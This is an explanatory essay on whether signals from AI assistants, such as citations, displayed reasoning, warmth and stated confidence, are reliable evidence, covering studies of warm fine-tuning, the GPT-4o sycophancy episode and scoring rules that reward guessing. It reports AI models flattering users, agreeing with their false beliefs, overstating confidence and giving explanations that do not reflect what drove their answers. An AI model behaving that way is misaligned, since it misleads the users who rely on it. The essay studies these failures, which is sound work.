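More searching can make citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's use of its search tools from 2 calls to 150, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 80% to 58%. Throughout, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were on topic, so the reports would have looked equally well sourced to a reader who only glanced at the links. In Search Arena, a model from the search company Perplexity won 64% of its comparisons when it took in more search results and 58% when it took in fewer. These studies changed different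 settings on different models, but together they suggest that looking more thorough can appeal to users even when the citations support fewer of the claims.

A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. Many of the answers that Oumi marked as right had links that did not fully support them. But supported claims do tend to be somewhat more accurate. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, claims supported by the adjacent citation had an average factuality score of 3.47, compared with 2.84 for claims with no support in anything the system had retrieved. These made up at least 15–20% of all claims.

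### Why checking is too rare to keep citations honest

Montgomery, quoted by WashU (2026), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, advises that readers "still need to check what they're told". In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, but most checked rarely, so the overall rate was 9.8%. That rate includes people who only moved the mouse over a citation number and saw a web address. Five citations prompted more people to check than one did (59 of 101, compared with 24 of 96) but did not raise trust any further.

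In Li and Aral's experiment, links led people to spend about six seconds more per question, but the difference shrank over the nine questions. An answer at the top of the page also reduces the need to visit other sites. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

By the earlier formula for occasional checks, a check rate of 9.8% keeps a sender honest only if the penalty is more than about 9 times the gain from a successful false claim. But a check that stops at the web address can't show whether the page supports the claim. If only one in ten of the readers who check went on to read the page, the penalty would have to be about 100 times the gain.

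The penalty also seems small. When people in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked a random citation, their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall noticeably. A shopper who catches a dealer lying can shop elsewhere and warn others, but a reader who finds one bad link may put it down to chance. Systematic audits like that of Xu and colleagues can reveal a pattern that no single reader would see, but they do little to help a reader judge the particular claim on the screen.

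### Errors in displayed reasoning

Readers can check displayed reasoning without opening another page, but they have to notice when a step is wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people. Each person saw one image with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step explanation and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers left out an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Separately, they reworded the explanations to sound hedged, neutral or confident. Participants reported whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

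| Explanation | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Readers did respond to the quality of the reasoning. Their trust fell by about a point for the errors they noticed most often, but much less when a step was missing, and about three in five people reported no error in those explanations. Readers probably also encounter omissions most often, because the researchers found them to be the most common kind of error in the unaltered reasoning of six models. Language models given the same task also missed omissions more often than contradictions or invented details, so an automated checker may not catch the omissions that readers miss.

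The rates in the table determine how much a reader learns from looking for errors and finding none. Suppose 30% of a system's explanations have a missing step and the rest are sound. A typical reader who finds no error should still put the chance of a missing step at about 24%. If the flaws were contradictions instead, the chance of a contradiction would fall from 30% to about 14%.

Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), and people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. Park and colleagues suggest that people examine the reasoning less when they agree with the conclusion. That is plausible, but noticing an error also gives people good reason to agree less, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations. Moral questions are an unusually hard test because readers can't look up the right verdict and often have their own view.

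Compared with a neutral tone, a confident tone reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 40% but hardly changed agreement or trust. The estimate covers both sound and flawed explanations, so a confident tone may have made people more reluctant to call anything an error as well as worse at spotting real ones. Either way, it weakened the check that displayed reasoning is supposed to allow. The experiment probably overstates how often people notice errors in ordinary use, because readers are rarely asked whether the reasoning contains one.

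### Whether the reasoning shown produced the answer

Displayed reasoning can support trust in two ways. It can be an argument for the answer, in which case its origin doesn't matter, since a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the model found it. It can also be an account of how the model reached the answer, which matters when the reader wants to predict what the model will do next. Suppose an assistant ranks job applicants and explains that it judged them by their experience. An employer who trusts the next ranking for that reason needs the explanation to be true. If the applicants' names also affected the ranking, the employer's trust would rest on a false account, even if every statement about their experience were correct.

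Jacovi and colleagues' first source of warranted trust was the system's reasoning, if the person can follow what the system really does. Displayed reasoning may not show this, because the model generates it as text, just as it generates the answer. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, since each new word depends on the text so far. An explanation written afterwards, like those in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, cannot have influenced the answer, even if it is convincing.

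Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its displayed reasoning by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after someone removes or corrupts a step, the answer probably did not depend on that step. Other researchers measure how strongly an explanation supports its answer. According to Park and colleagues' summary of this work, a large portion of models' explanations are inconsistent with their answers. An explanation that conflicts with the answer can't be a full account of how the model reached it, and a consistent one may not be either, because the model can produce it after reaching the answer.

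Citations can also mislead readers about where an answer came from. Ding and colleagues attached pages to answers that GPT-4 had already written, and nothing on the screen revealed this. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, which covers controlled experiments and the donated conversations, reports that between 14% and 53% of the claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages the system had retrieved but not cited. This matters little to a reader checking whether a claim is true, since a page that supports the claim is good evidence whether or not the model used it, but it matters more to someone who wants to know what the system relies on, such as a publisher whose work it used without credit.

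Checking the steps in a model's explanation won't reveal an influence that the model doesn't mention. The employer would have to change a detail and compare the results, for instance by submitting the same application under a different name. If the ranking changes while the explanation still mentions only experience, the explanation was incomplete. This test takes more effort than reading the explanation, and most users have no reason to run it unless they already suspect a problem.

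## Warmth in AI assistants

Readers can check a citation by opening it, but they can't check a friendly manner that way. Many popular assistants are now friendly. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, point out that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that apps such as Replika and Character.ai are built for friendship and romance. They define a model's warmth as the degree to which its wording leads users to infer good intentions.

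### Good intentions and ability

Social psychologists have found that people judge one another mainly on warmth, meaning whether someone intends to help or harm, and on competence, meaning whether they can do what they intend. A warm manner is evidence of good intentions but hardly any evidence of skill. A kind neighbour, for example, may know nothing about tax.

Between people, warmth is fairly good evidence of intentions. Giving someone attention takes time, and a person who doesn't care has to keep pretending for as long as the relationship lasts. Con artists manage to do this, as mimics do with any signal that is useful to fake, but most people who are kind to someone for years do wish them well.

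Once a developer has trained an assistant to be warm, the warmth appears in every reply to every user with no further effort. A developer that wants to help its users has a reason to do this, and so does one that only wants them to spend more time with the assistant. If both kinds of developer do so equally often, then by Bayes' rule warmth is no evidence of what the assistant was built to do. Warmth also can't help a user pick out the right answers if the wrong ones are just as friendly.

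Warmth could even be a sign that an answer is less reliable. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to keep relationships pleasant. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so Ibrahim and colleagues expected that a model trained to sound warmer would also learn to avoid contradicting people.

### Five models retrained to sound warmer

The researchers started with 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 conversations that users had shared. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, which means they trained finished models a little further on a small set of examples. The models were GPT-4o itself, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

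To confirm that the training worked, the researchers used an automatic measure that compares how probable a reply is after phrases like "my friend said" and "the stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer. The automatic score rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

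Both versions answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical exam questions reworded as if a relative were asking, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgements. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the question set. The warm versions had higher error rates on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between models and question sets, the average increase was 7.43 points.

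The researchers then added to each question a sentence in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship to the model or said how much was at stake. In other versions, the user also stated a wrong answer as their own belief.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.87 |
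| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship to the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference in particular | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, for example by agreeing with a user's false belief. The 11-point gap overstates how much sycophancy warmth added, because the warm models also made about 7 more errors per 100 questions when the user stated no belief. The false belief accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

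The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* compares two answers to the question of whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker on 30 April 1945. The warm version's answer began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and claimed that declassified American documents supported the idea that he had escaped. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026) adds a medical example. Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, a warm model replied that it was fascinating how coughing sometimes brought relief.

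### Where the headline of 10 to 30 points comes from

In the abstract of their Nature paper, Ibrahim and colleagues report that warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and many news readers will have seen only that range. They don't explain how they arrived at it, and most of the averages in their table are below it. Only the averages for prompts that include sadness or a false belief reach 10 points, and none is much above 12.

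Losses varied far more between models than the averages suggest. In the researchers' plots for each model across the four question sets, GPT-4o's losses stay below 10 points, while some of Qwen-32b's exceed 20. The range in the abstract therefore fits the most affected models in the conditions where their losses were largest. For an ordinary question with nothing added, 7.43 points is the better estimate.

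Ibrahim and colleagues also report the average increase as 60% in relative terms. That figure is accurate, but it is large partly because the original models made few errors on some question sets, so a rise of a few percentage points was a large relative increase.

Suppose an assistant answers 80% of questions correctly, its warm version answers 72.6% correctly, and users meet the two equally often. The warm version then gives 47.6% of the right answers and 57.8% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a warm tone should lower a user's trust in an answer from 76.3%, the average accuracy of the two versions, to 72.6%. The reduction is small, but a friendly manner invites users to trust the answer more.

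### Other explanations the researchers tested

Fine-tuning can damage a model in general, so a drop in accuracy may not be due to warmth. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models two standard tests, of broad knowledge and school mathematics. The warm versions did about as well as the originals, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm versions also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who ran only these tests would have seen almost nothing wrong.

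Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and longer replies tended to contain fewer errors. Controlling for length reduced the average increase in error rate only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The most informative check was fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning itself doesn't explain the warm models' drop in accuracy. But the cold replies were also blunter than the warm ones, which deliberately contained validating language. A model that learns to validate people's feelings may also start to validate their claims, in which case the validation, rather than the friendliness, would cause the harm.

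Finally, the researchers instructed three original models to be warm, without fine-tuning them. Accuracy fell less than it did after fine-tuning, and less consistently. But when users stated false beliefs, it fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama.

### What the study leaves open

Ibrahim and colleagues tested one training method and plain instructions, and say that other methods may have different effects. Large developers use longer and more elaborate training, and the five models date from 2024. People may also rarely combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question in one message. But the training conversations were general, and a companion app trained on intimate conversations might do worse.

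The study also compares two versions of the same model, whereas people choose between assistants from different companies. Among those, the friendlier assistant may still be the more accurate one, because a larger budget pays for both qualities, as it does for polished interfaces and good predictions.

The researchers also measured only the models, not how much users trusted them. The warm version's extra errors do more harm if users trust it more, and no harm if they trust it correspondingly less.

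### How tone and agreement affect trust

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. Half got a neutral chatbot. The others saw the same answers rewritten to open with "Amazing question!" and to include emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

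When the chatbot was wrong, people's odds of choosing its answer were about twice as high if it was warm. Someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 58% chance with the warm one. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on how much people already trusted chatbots, with 82 people checking web pages for all six questions and 63 for none.

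Yazan and colleagues present this as evidence that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, although that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. Together, the two estimates suggest that warmth made people somewhat more willing to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. If an assistant were nearly always right, this would do little harm and might help people who doubt it too much. Overall, people with the warm chatbot were about as accurate as the others.

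The same researchers found no such effect in a second experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026). They asked 407 people whether an invented city should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier, as its experts advised. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. Adding praise and emojis did not change people's trust in the assistant or their final decisions. When the assistant did not also tailor its explanations to the person's job or hobbies, they made it less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. The researchers suggest that the praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that the emojis made the assistant seem less competent.

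The difference may be because participants had nothing at stake in the invented city, whereas the factual questions had right answers and participants earned a small bonus for finding them. In both experiments, people also rated the neutral assistant above the midpoint of the warmth scale, so the comparison was between a fairly friendly assistant and a very friendly one. A cold assistant might have produced a larger gap.

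Agreement seems to matter more than tone. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments on interpersonal conflicts with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed one of their own real conflicts with an assistant that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In another, 804 people read a reply to an invented person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong.

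In these two experiments, people placed 6–8% more trust in the ability of the assistant that took their side and 6–9% more in its integrity, and they were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. In the experiment with invented quarrels, the extra trust was misplaced by the standard of the Reddit verdicts, because the assistant that took people's side had worse judgement.

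The size of the effect is harder to interpret. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, reports that in the live conversations one assistant was told to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and the other to treat it as unjustified, regardless of the merits of the case. People who had behaved reasonably had good grounds to distrust the second assistant, so their reaction to its unfair criticism may explain part of the gap.

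Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the replies about invented quarrels in the tone of a close friend. Tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but it slightly affected their trust in the assistant's integrity. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* quotes Lee as telling reporters that "it's really about what the AI tells you about your actions".

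Two smaller experiments found that sycophancy can reduce trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people did a task with a model, and those whose model went along with factual errors relied on it only 58% of the time and trusted it less afterwards. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) had 224 people talk to models that were either complimentary or neutral, and that either kept their position or moved towards the user's. Moving towards the user's position lowered people's trust in a complimentary model but raised their trust in a neutral one.

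These results fit together if people lose trust only when they notice the sycophancy. They can notice it when a model endorses a false fact, or when it compliments them while changing its position. It is harder to notice in a quarrel, where there is no correct answer to check against, or when the assistant calmly adopts the user's view, as if the user had convinced it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the assistant that took their side "objective" or "fair". If this reading is right, developers who remove the gushing tone but leave the agreement make sycophancy harder to notice.

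### How training on approval selects what pleases

Developers have a direct reason to look for whatever users like. Many assistants go through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The rating can combine several things, including whether users approve. In the simplest case,

$$R=w_c\,C+w_a\,A$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, $A$ is the share of users who approve, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_a$ set how much each counts.

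Suppose a user states a false belief. Correcting it would please 30% of such users, and agreeing would please 80%. If training gives correctness a weight of $w_c$ and approval a weight of $w_a$, the correct reply gets a reward of $w_c+0.3w_a$ and the sycophantic one gets $0.8w_a$. Training therefore favours the sycophantic reply when approval has more than twice the weight of correctness.

User approval is a useful measure when users can tell a good reply from a bad one, for instance because the code runs or the recipe works. When they can't, approval depends on how a reply looks and feels, not on whether it is right. Training then increases whatever people like in replies they cannot check, such as friendliness, a confident tone or extra citations. In Search Arena, people preferred replies with more citations even when the citations were irrelevant. Because the model gives these features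 to right and wrong replies alike, they no longer help users tell which replies are right. Unlike fraud, this can happen without anyone intending it.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

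The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had written earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, which pushed the model towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

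The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who liked it. That test mainly measured user approval, which the training had rewarded, so it could hardly reveal that the model was winning approval in the wrong way. The other tests looked good too, but none of those that could delay a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

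One company's account of one release doesn't show how common sycophancy is. But Ibrahim and colleagues made models more sycophantic just by training them on warmer text, so the problem can arise without a reward based on approval. Companies also have little commercial reason to remove agreeable behaviour that makes people more likely to come back, unless users come to see it as a fault, as they did with GPT-4o.

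### The case for a warm assistant

Kindness can be the help that a grieving or frightened person came for, and it has value whether or not it is evidence of anything. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10% expressed positive feelings about it, including a report that validation had improved someone's mental health, and about 9% expressed serious concerns, for example that it could reinforce harmful thoughts. People who post about a chatbot aren't typical users, and someone who feels better after being told they were right can't easily tell whether they were actually right.

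Comfort from an AI assistant may also cause harm later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. This is evidence against an assistant that always agrees, but not against one that is kind and still disagrees.

A friendly assistant may also get people to say more. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that users already disclose more to AI than to other people, but there is less evidence that warmth is the reason. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises an experiment in which two conversational styles led people to word their disclosures differently, while several other measures stayed the same. If warmth draws out more detail, it could make advice more accurate. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, people often left out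 symptoms, and the models did much better when they had the full description. Ibrahim and colleagues could not have detected this gain, because their questions already contained everything the model needed.

Warmth may matter most to people who would otherwise ask nobody. Suppose 50 of 100 people with a problem would consult a neutral assistant that is right 80% of the time, and more would consult a warm one that is right 73% of the time. If a right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses 1 and asking nobody gives 0, the neutral assistant's total gain is 30. The warm one needs at least 66 users to match that, which seems possible. If a wrong answer loses 3, as in the earlier example, the neutral assistant still gains 10, while the warm one loses an average of 0.08 per user and so does more harm the more people it attracts. Reaching more people is therefore a strong argument for warmth when the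 questions are everyday worries, and a weak one when they are questions such as whether to stop taking a medicine.

### Training for warmth and accuracy together

All of these calculations assume that warmth must reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues think it may not, and suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Some of their results are consistent with this, since GPT-4o lost much less accuracy than Qwen-32b, and models that were only told to be warm lost less than models trained to be warm.

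A reply can be both warm and critical. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o expressed the message that a person was in the wrong as a close friend would. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) does this on a larger scale, with training texts at five levels of warmth. On the prompts that tested disagreement, no text at any level endorsed the user's view. An automatic classifier told cold, neutral and warm texts apart 74% of the time, so the differences in warmth were real, though neighbouring levels were hard to distinguish.

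Good training texts don't guarantee a good model, however. Ibrahim and colleagues also told GPT-4o to keep every fact when it rewrote their conversations, and a check of 50 rewritten replies was meant to confirm that it did. Models trained on the rewritten conversations still became less accurate. Including many examples of warm disagreement might prevent this, because they show the model what to do when kindness and accuracy conflict, but we can't tell from the quality of the texts alone.

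*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) responds to the Nature study's findings, which first appeared in 2025. It argues that a model should be warm only when warmth suits the task. The researchers built training data that is direct, firm, professional or warm depending on the subject, and separately trained models with rewards for empathy and for the quality and length of replies. They also wrote a test that puts factual questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate messages, the kind of setting in which the Nature study's warm models lost the most accuracy. If models can pass such a test, developers could offer a warm assistant without making it less reliable.

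## How an assistant's signals can be kept honest

In Spence's account, schooling sorts workers because it is harder for some than for others, but a language model can write "I am certain" as easily when its answer is wrong as when it is right. The model also loses nothing when a user acts on a bad answer. Anything that keeps its signals honest therefore has to work through training, which shapes how the model writes, or through the company that trains it, which can lose customers, its reputation or a court case.

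Unlike a tuition fee, which a student weighs against the benefit of a degree, a penalty in training gives the model habits that can carry over into conversations nobody checks. If a habit of hedging doubtful answers carries over, it protects even users who could never detect false confidence. But the developer chooses which habits to reward, so it is the real sender of the signal, and its incentives depend on who is checking. An insurer that compares thousands of an assistant's answers with the outcomes can see when "90% sure" answers are right only 75% of the time and switch to another provider, but someone who asks one question about a rash can't detect that pattern.

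### Whether reliability is all that matters

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue that developers needn't build machines that deserve trust in the full moral sense, because it is enough to tell people how reliable the machines are. On their account, trusting someone means expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons, and software has no such reasons. People rely on judgements of character when they don't know how well someone does a job. A score that shows how often a system gets similar cases right gives them that information, and recent experiments suggest that people who see such scores calibrate their trust better. Dorsch and Deroy restrict their claim to systems trained on data with known right answers, such as a tool that helps child welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate.

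A general assistant has no such score for most of what people ask it. A developer can also choose to publish flattering scores, so the developer's intent matters too. Suppose a travel assistant gets 95% of 1,000 test questions right, but none of the questions concerned hotels, and its developer earns a commission from one hotel chain. A user who learns of the commission should trust the hotel recommendations less, even though the score hasn't changed.

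Dorsch and Deroy could reply that an assistant that steers people towards one hotel chain is simply unreliable at recommending hotels, and that a better test would expose this. That is true, so the disagreement is about how much anyone can test. Knowing the developer's motives adds nothing when tests cover everything a user relies on, but what the developer stands to gain is some of the best evidence available about cases the tests miss.

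### Scoring rules that make honesty pay

If a developer wants a model to state its confidence honestly, the reward in training has to be highest when it does. The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, has this property. Suppose a model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states $q$. Its expected loss is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

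The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the model states, and the second is zero only when $q=p$. A model that is 60% sure expects a loss of 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.40 if it says 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest reporting earns the best expected score. Many natural-looking rules aren't proper. If the loss were the plain gap between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring, the same model would do best by claiming certainty:

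| Stated confidence (true chance 60%) | Expected Brier loss | Expected loss under the plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The Brier score also rewards discrimination. The assistant that is right 87.5% of the time when it is sure and 25% of the time when it hedges has an average loss of 0.13 if it states those two figures as its confidence, and 0.21 if it states its overall accuracy of 70% every time.

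A proper rule can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about a similar rule, which rewards a model for answering only when its chance of being right exceeds a set threshold. The rule gives the model an incentive to answer at the right times but doesn't ensure that it knows that chance.

Other rewards can also undo a proper rule. Suppose users like confident replies, and training adds a bonus of $b\,q$ for their approval. The model then does best by stating $p+b/2$, up to a maximum of 100%. With $b=0.2$, it should say 70% when it is 60% sure, and 100% whenever it is at least 90% sure. The inflation does little harm if the user learns to subtract ten points, but it erases the differences at the top of the scale, where people are most likely to act without checking. *I-CALM* (2026) cites research in which training on human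 feedback amplified overconfident language, which is what we would expect from such a bonus.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers also judge their models by public tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model graded this way to a student taking an exam. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever there is any chance of success. A model that always guesses therefore gets a higher score than one with the same knowledge that says "I don't know" when it is unsure.

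The later version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), examines ten influential benchmarks and finds only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that one, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer containing factual errors. The article also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The penalty scores below follow from its figures:

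| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined to answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points per 100 questions, 1 point off for a wrong answer | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini under ordinary grading, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When GPT-5-mini gave an answer, it was right 43% of the time, compared with 21% for o4-mini.

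Kalai and colleagues propose taking points off for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points, answering is worthwhile only when

$$p-L(1-p)>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 3 makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90%. (*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes that the 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 where it needs 3. With a penalty of 2, a model should answer whenever it is more than two-thirds sure.)

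To see how grading affects developers' choices, researchers added a safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each model answered twice, and the system replied "I don't know" if the answers conflicted. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who went by the scores would therefore keep the safeguard only when the question stated the penalty.

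Stating the penalty didn't make the models well calibrated, though. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) could show where such failures arise, because it tells the model the penalty, then has it state its confidence and decide whether to answer. If the model states 60% confidence and still answers when the penalty is 3, its decision doesn't follow from its stated confidence.

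A more basic limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users seldom tell an assistant how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and to bluff otherwise. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore deducts 4 points for each wrong answer without mentioning the penalty to the products it tests. This measures how the products behave as sold. Stating the penalty measures whether a model can adjust when asked, and good results there are weak evidence of how it behaves when no penalty is mentioned.

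Kalai and two of the three other researchers have worked for OpenAI, and they put much of the blame on tests that other organisations run. Developers share the responsibility, because they choose which tests to advertise and train towards. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on who makes it, and it suggests that users don't simply have to accept confident wrong answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says such errors are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

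### Auditing a signal

Training and grading affect what a signal is likely to be worth, but only measurement shows what it is worth in a product. A developer, a large customer or a regulator could carry out the same audit:

1. For a sample of real questions, record the signal that came with each answer and whether the answer was right.
2. Work out the accuracy at each level of the signal.
3. Show the answers to people like the product's users and ask how likely each one is to be right.
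4. Compare their estimates with the accuracy.
5. Repeat all this after any change to the model, the interface or the people using it.

Suppose a company audits 1,000 answers from an assistant that uses three phrases:

| Wording | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Users' average estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure" | 600 | 510 | 85% | 92% | 7 points too high |
| "Probably" | 250 | 150 | 60% | 80% | 20 points too high |
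| "I'm not sure" | 150 | 60 | 40% | 35% | 5 points too low |

The signal is informative, since accuracy falls from 85% to 40% as the wording weakens. The main problem is the word "probably", which users take to mean an 80% chance of being right. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, acting is worthwhile when that chance is above 75%, so users act on the "probably" answers and lose 150 points on them. Acting only on the sure answers would earn 240 points per 1,000 questions, versus 90 for acting on both. The company could replace "probably" with a weaker phrase or tell users how often such answers are right. It should keep the wording in the last row, because with only 150 answers the margin of error is about 8 points and the gap could be due to chance.

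Now suppose an update raises the assistant's overall accuracy from 72% to 76%, but the new version attaches "I'm sure" to 850 answers, of which 680 are right, so sure answers are now right 80% of the time. A user who acts only on sure answers earns 170 points per 1,000 questions, down from 240 with the old version, but a developer who tracked only accuracy would have reported an improvement.

The same table works for any signal users notice, such as citations or a friendly tone. If an assistant is equally warm in every reply, the table for warmth has only one row, so there is nothing to compare. The company should also make separate tables for groups of users who ask different kinds of questions, because a signal can be accurate on average but wrong for each group.

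Developers are most likely to skip step 3. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for reporting how thoroughly a system has been studied for a particular task. It assigns one of four levels to each of performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. A high performance rating means the developer knows how well the system works, even if it works badly. Level 3 requires systematic testing of the system on the task itself, and only level 4 requires measuring how well people do when they use it. Steinmetz and colleagues consider level 4 out of reach for most systems, so most users can't expect the kind of evidence that step 3 produces.

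An audit that the developer pays for has the same weakness as a seal that the certified website pays for. Publishing the questions, answers and table would let a customer repeat part of the audit, which is harder to do with a seal.

### Certificates and proofs

Users can't carry out audits themselves, so companies may offer them a certificate instead. Formal verification is a stronger option for some systems. It uses a program to prove mathematically that a system has some property for every possible input, whereas an ordinary test covers only the cases in it. For an automated investment adviser, the property might be that a customer who wants to avoid risk always gets a low-risk portfolio. If the property doesn't hold, the program can return an input for which it fails.

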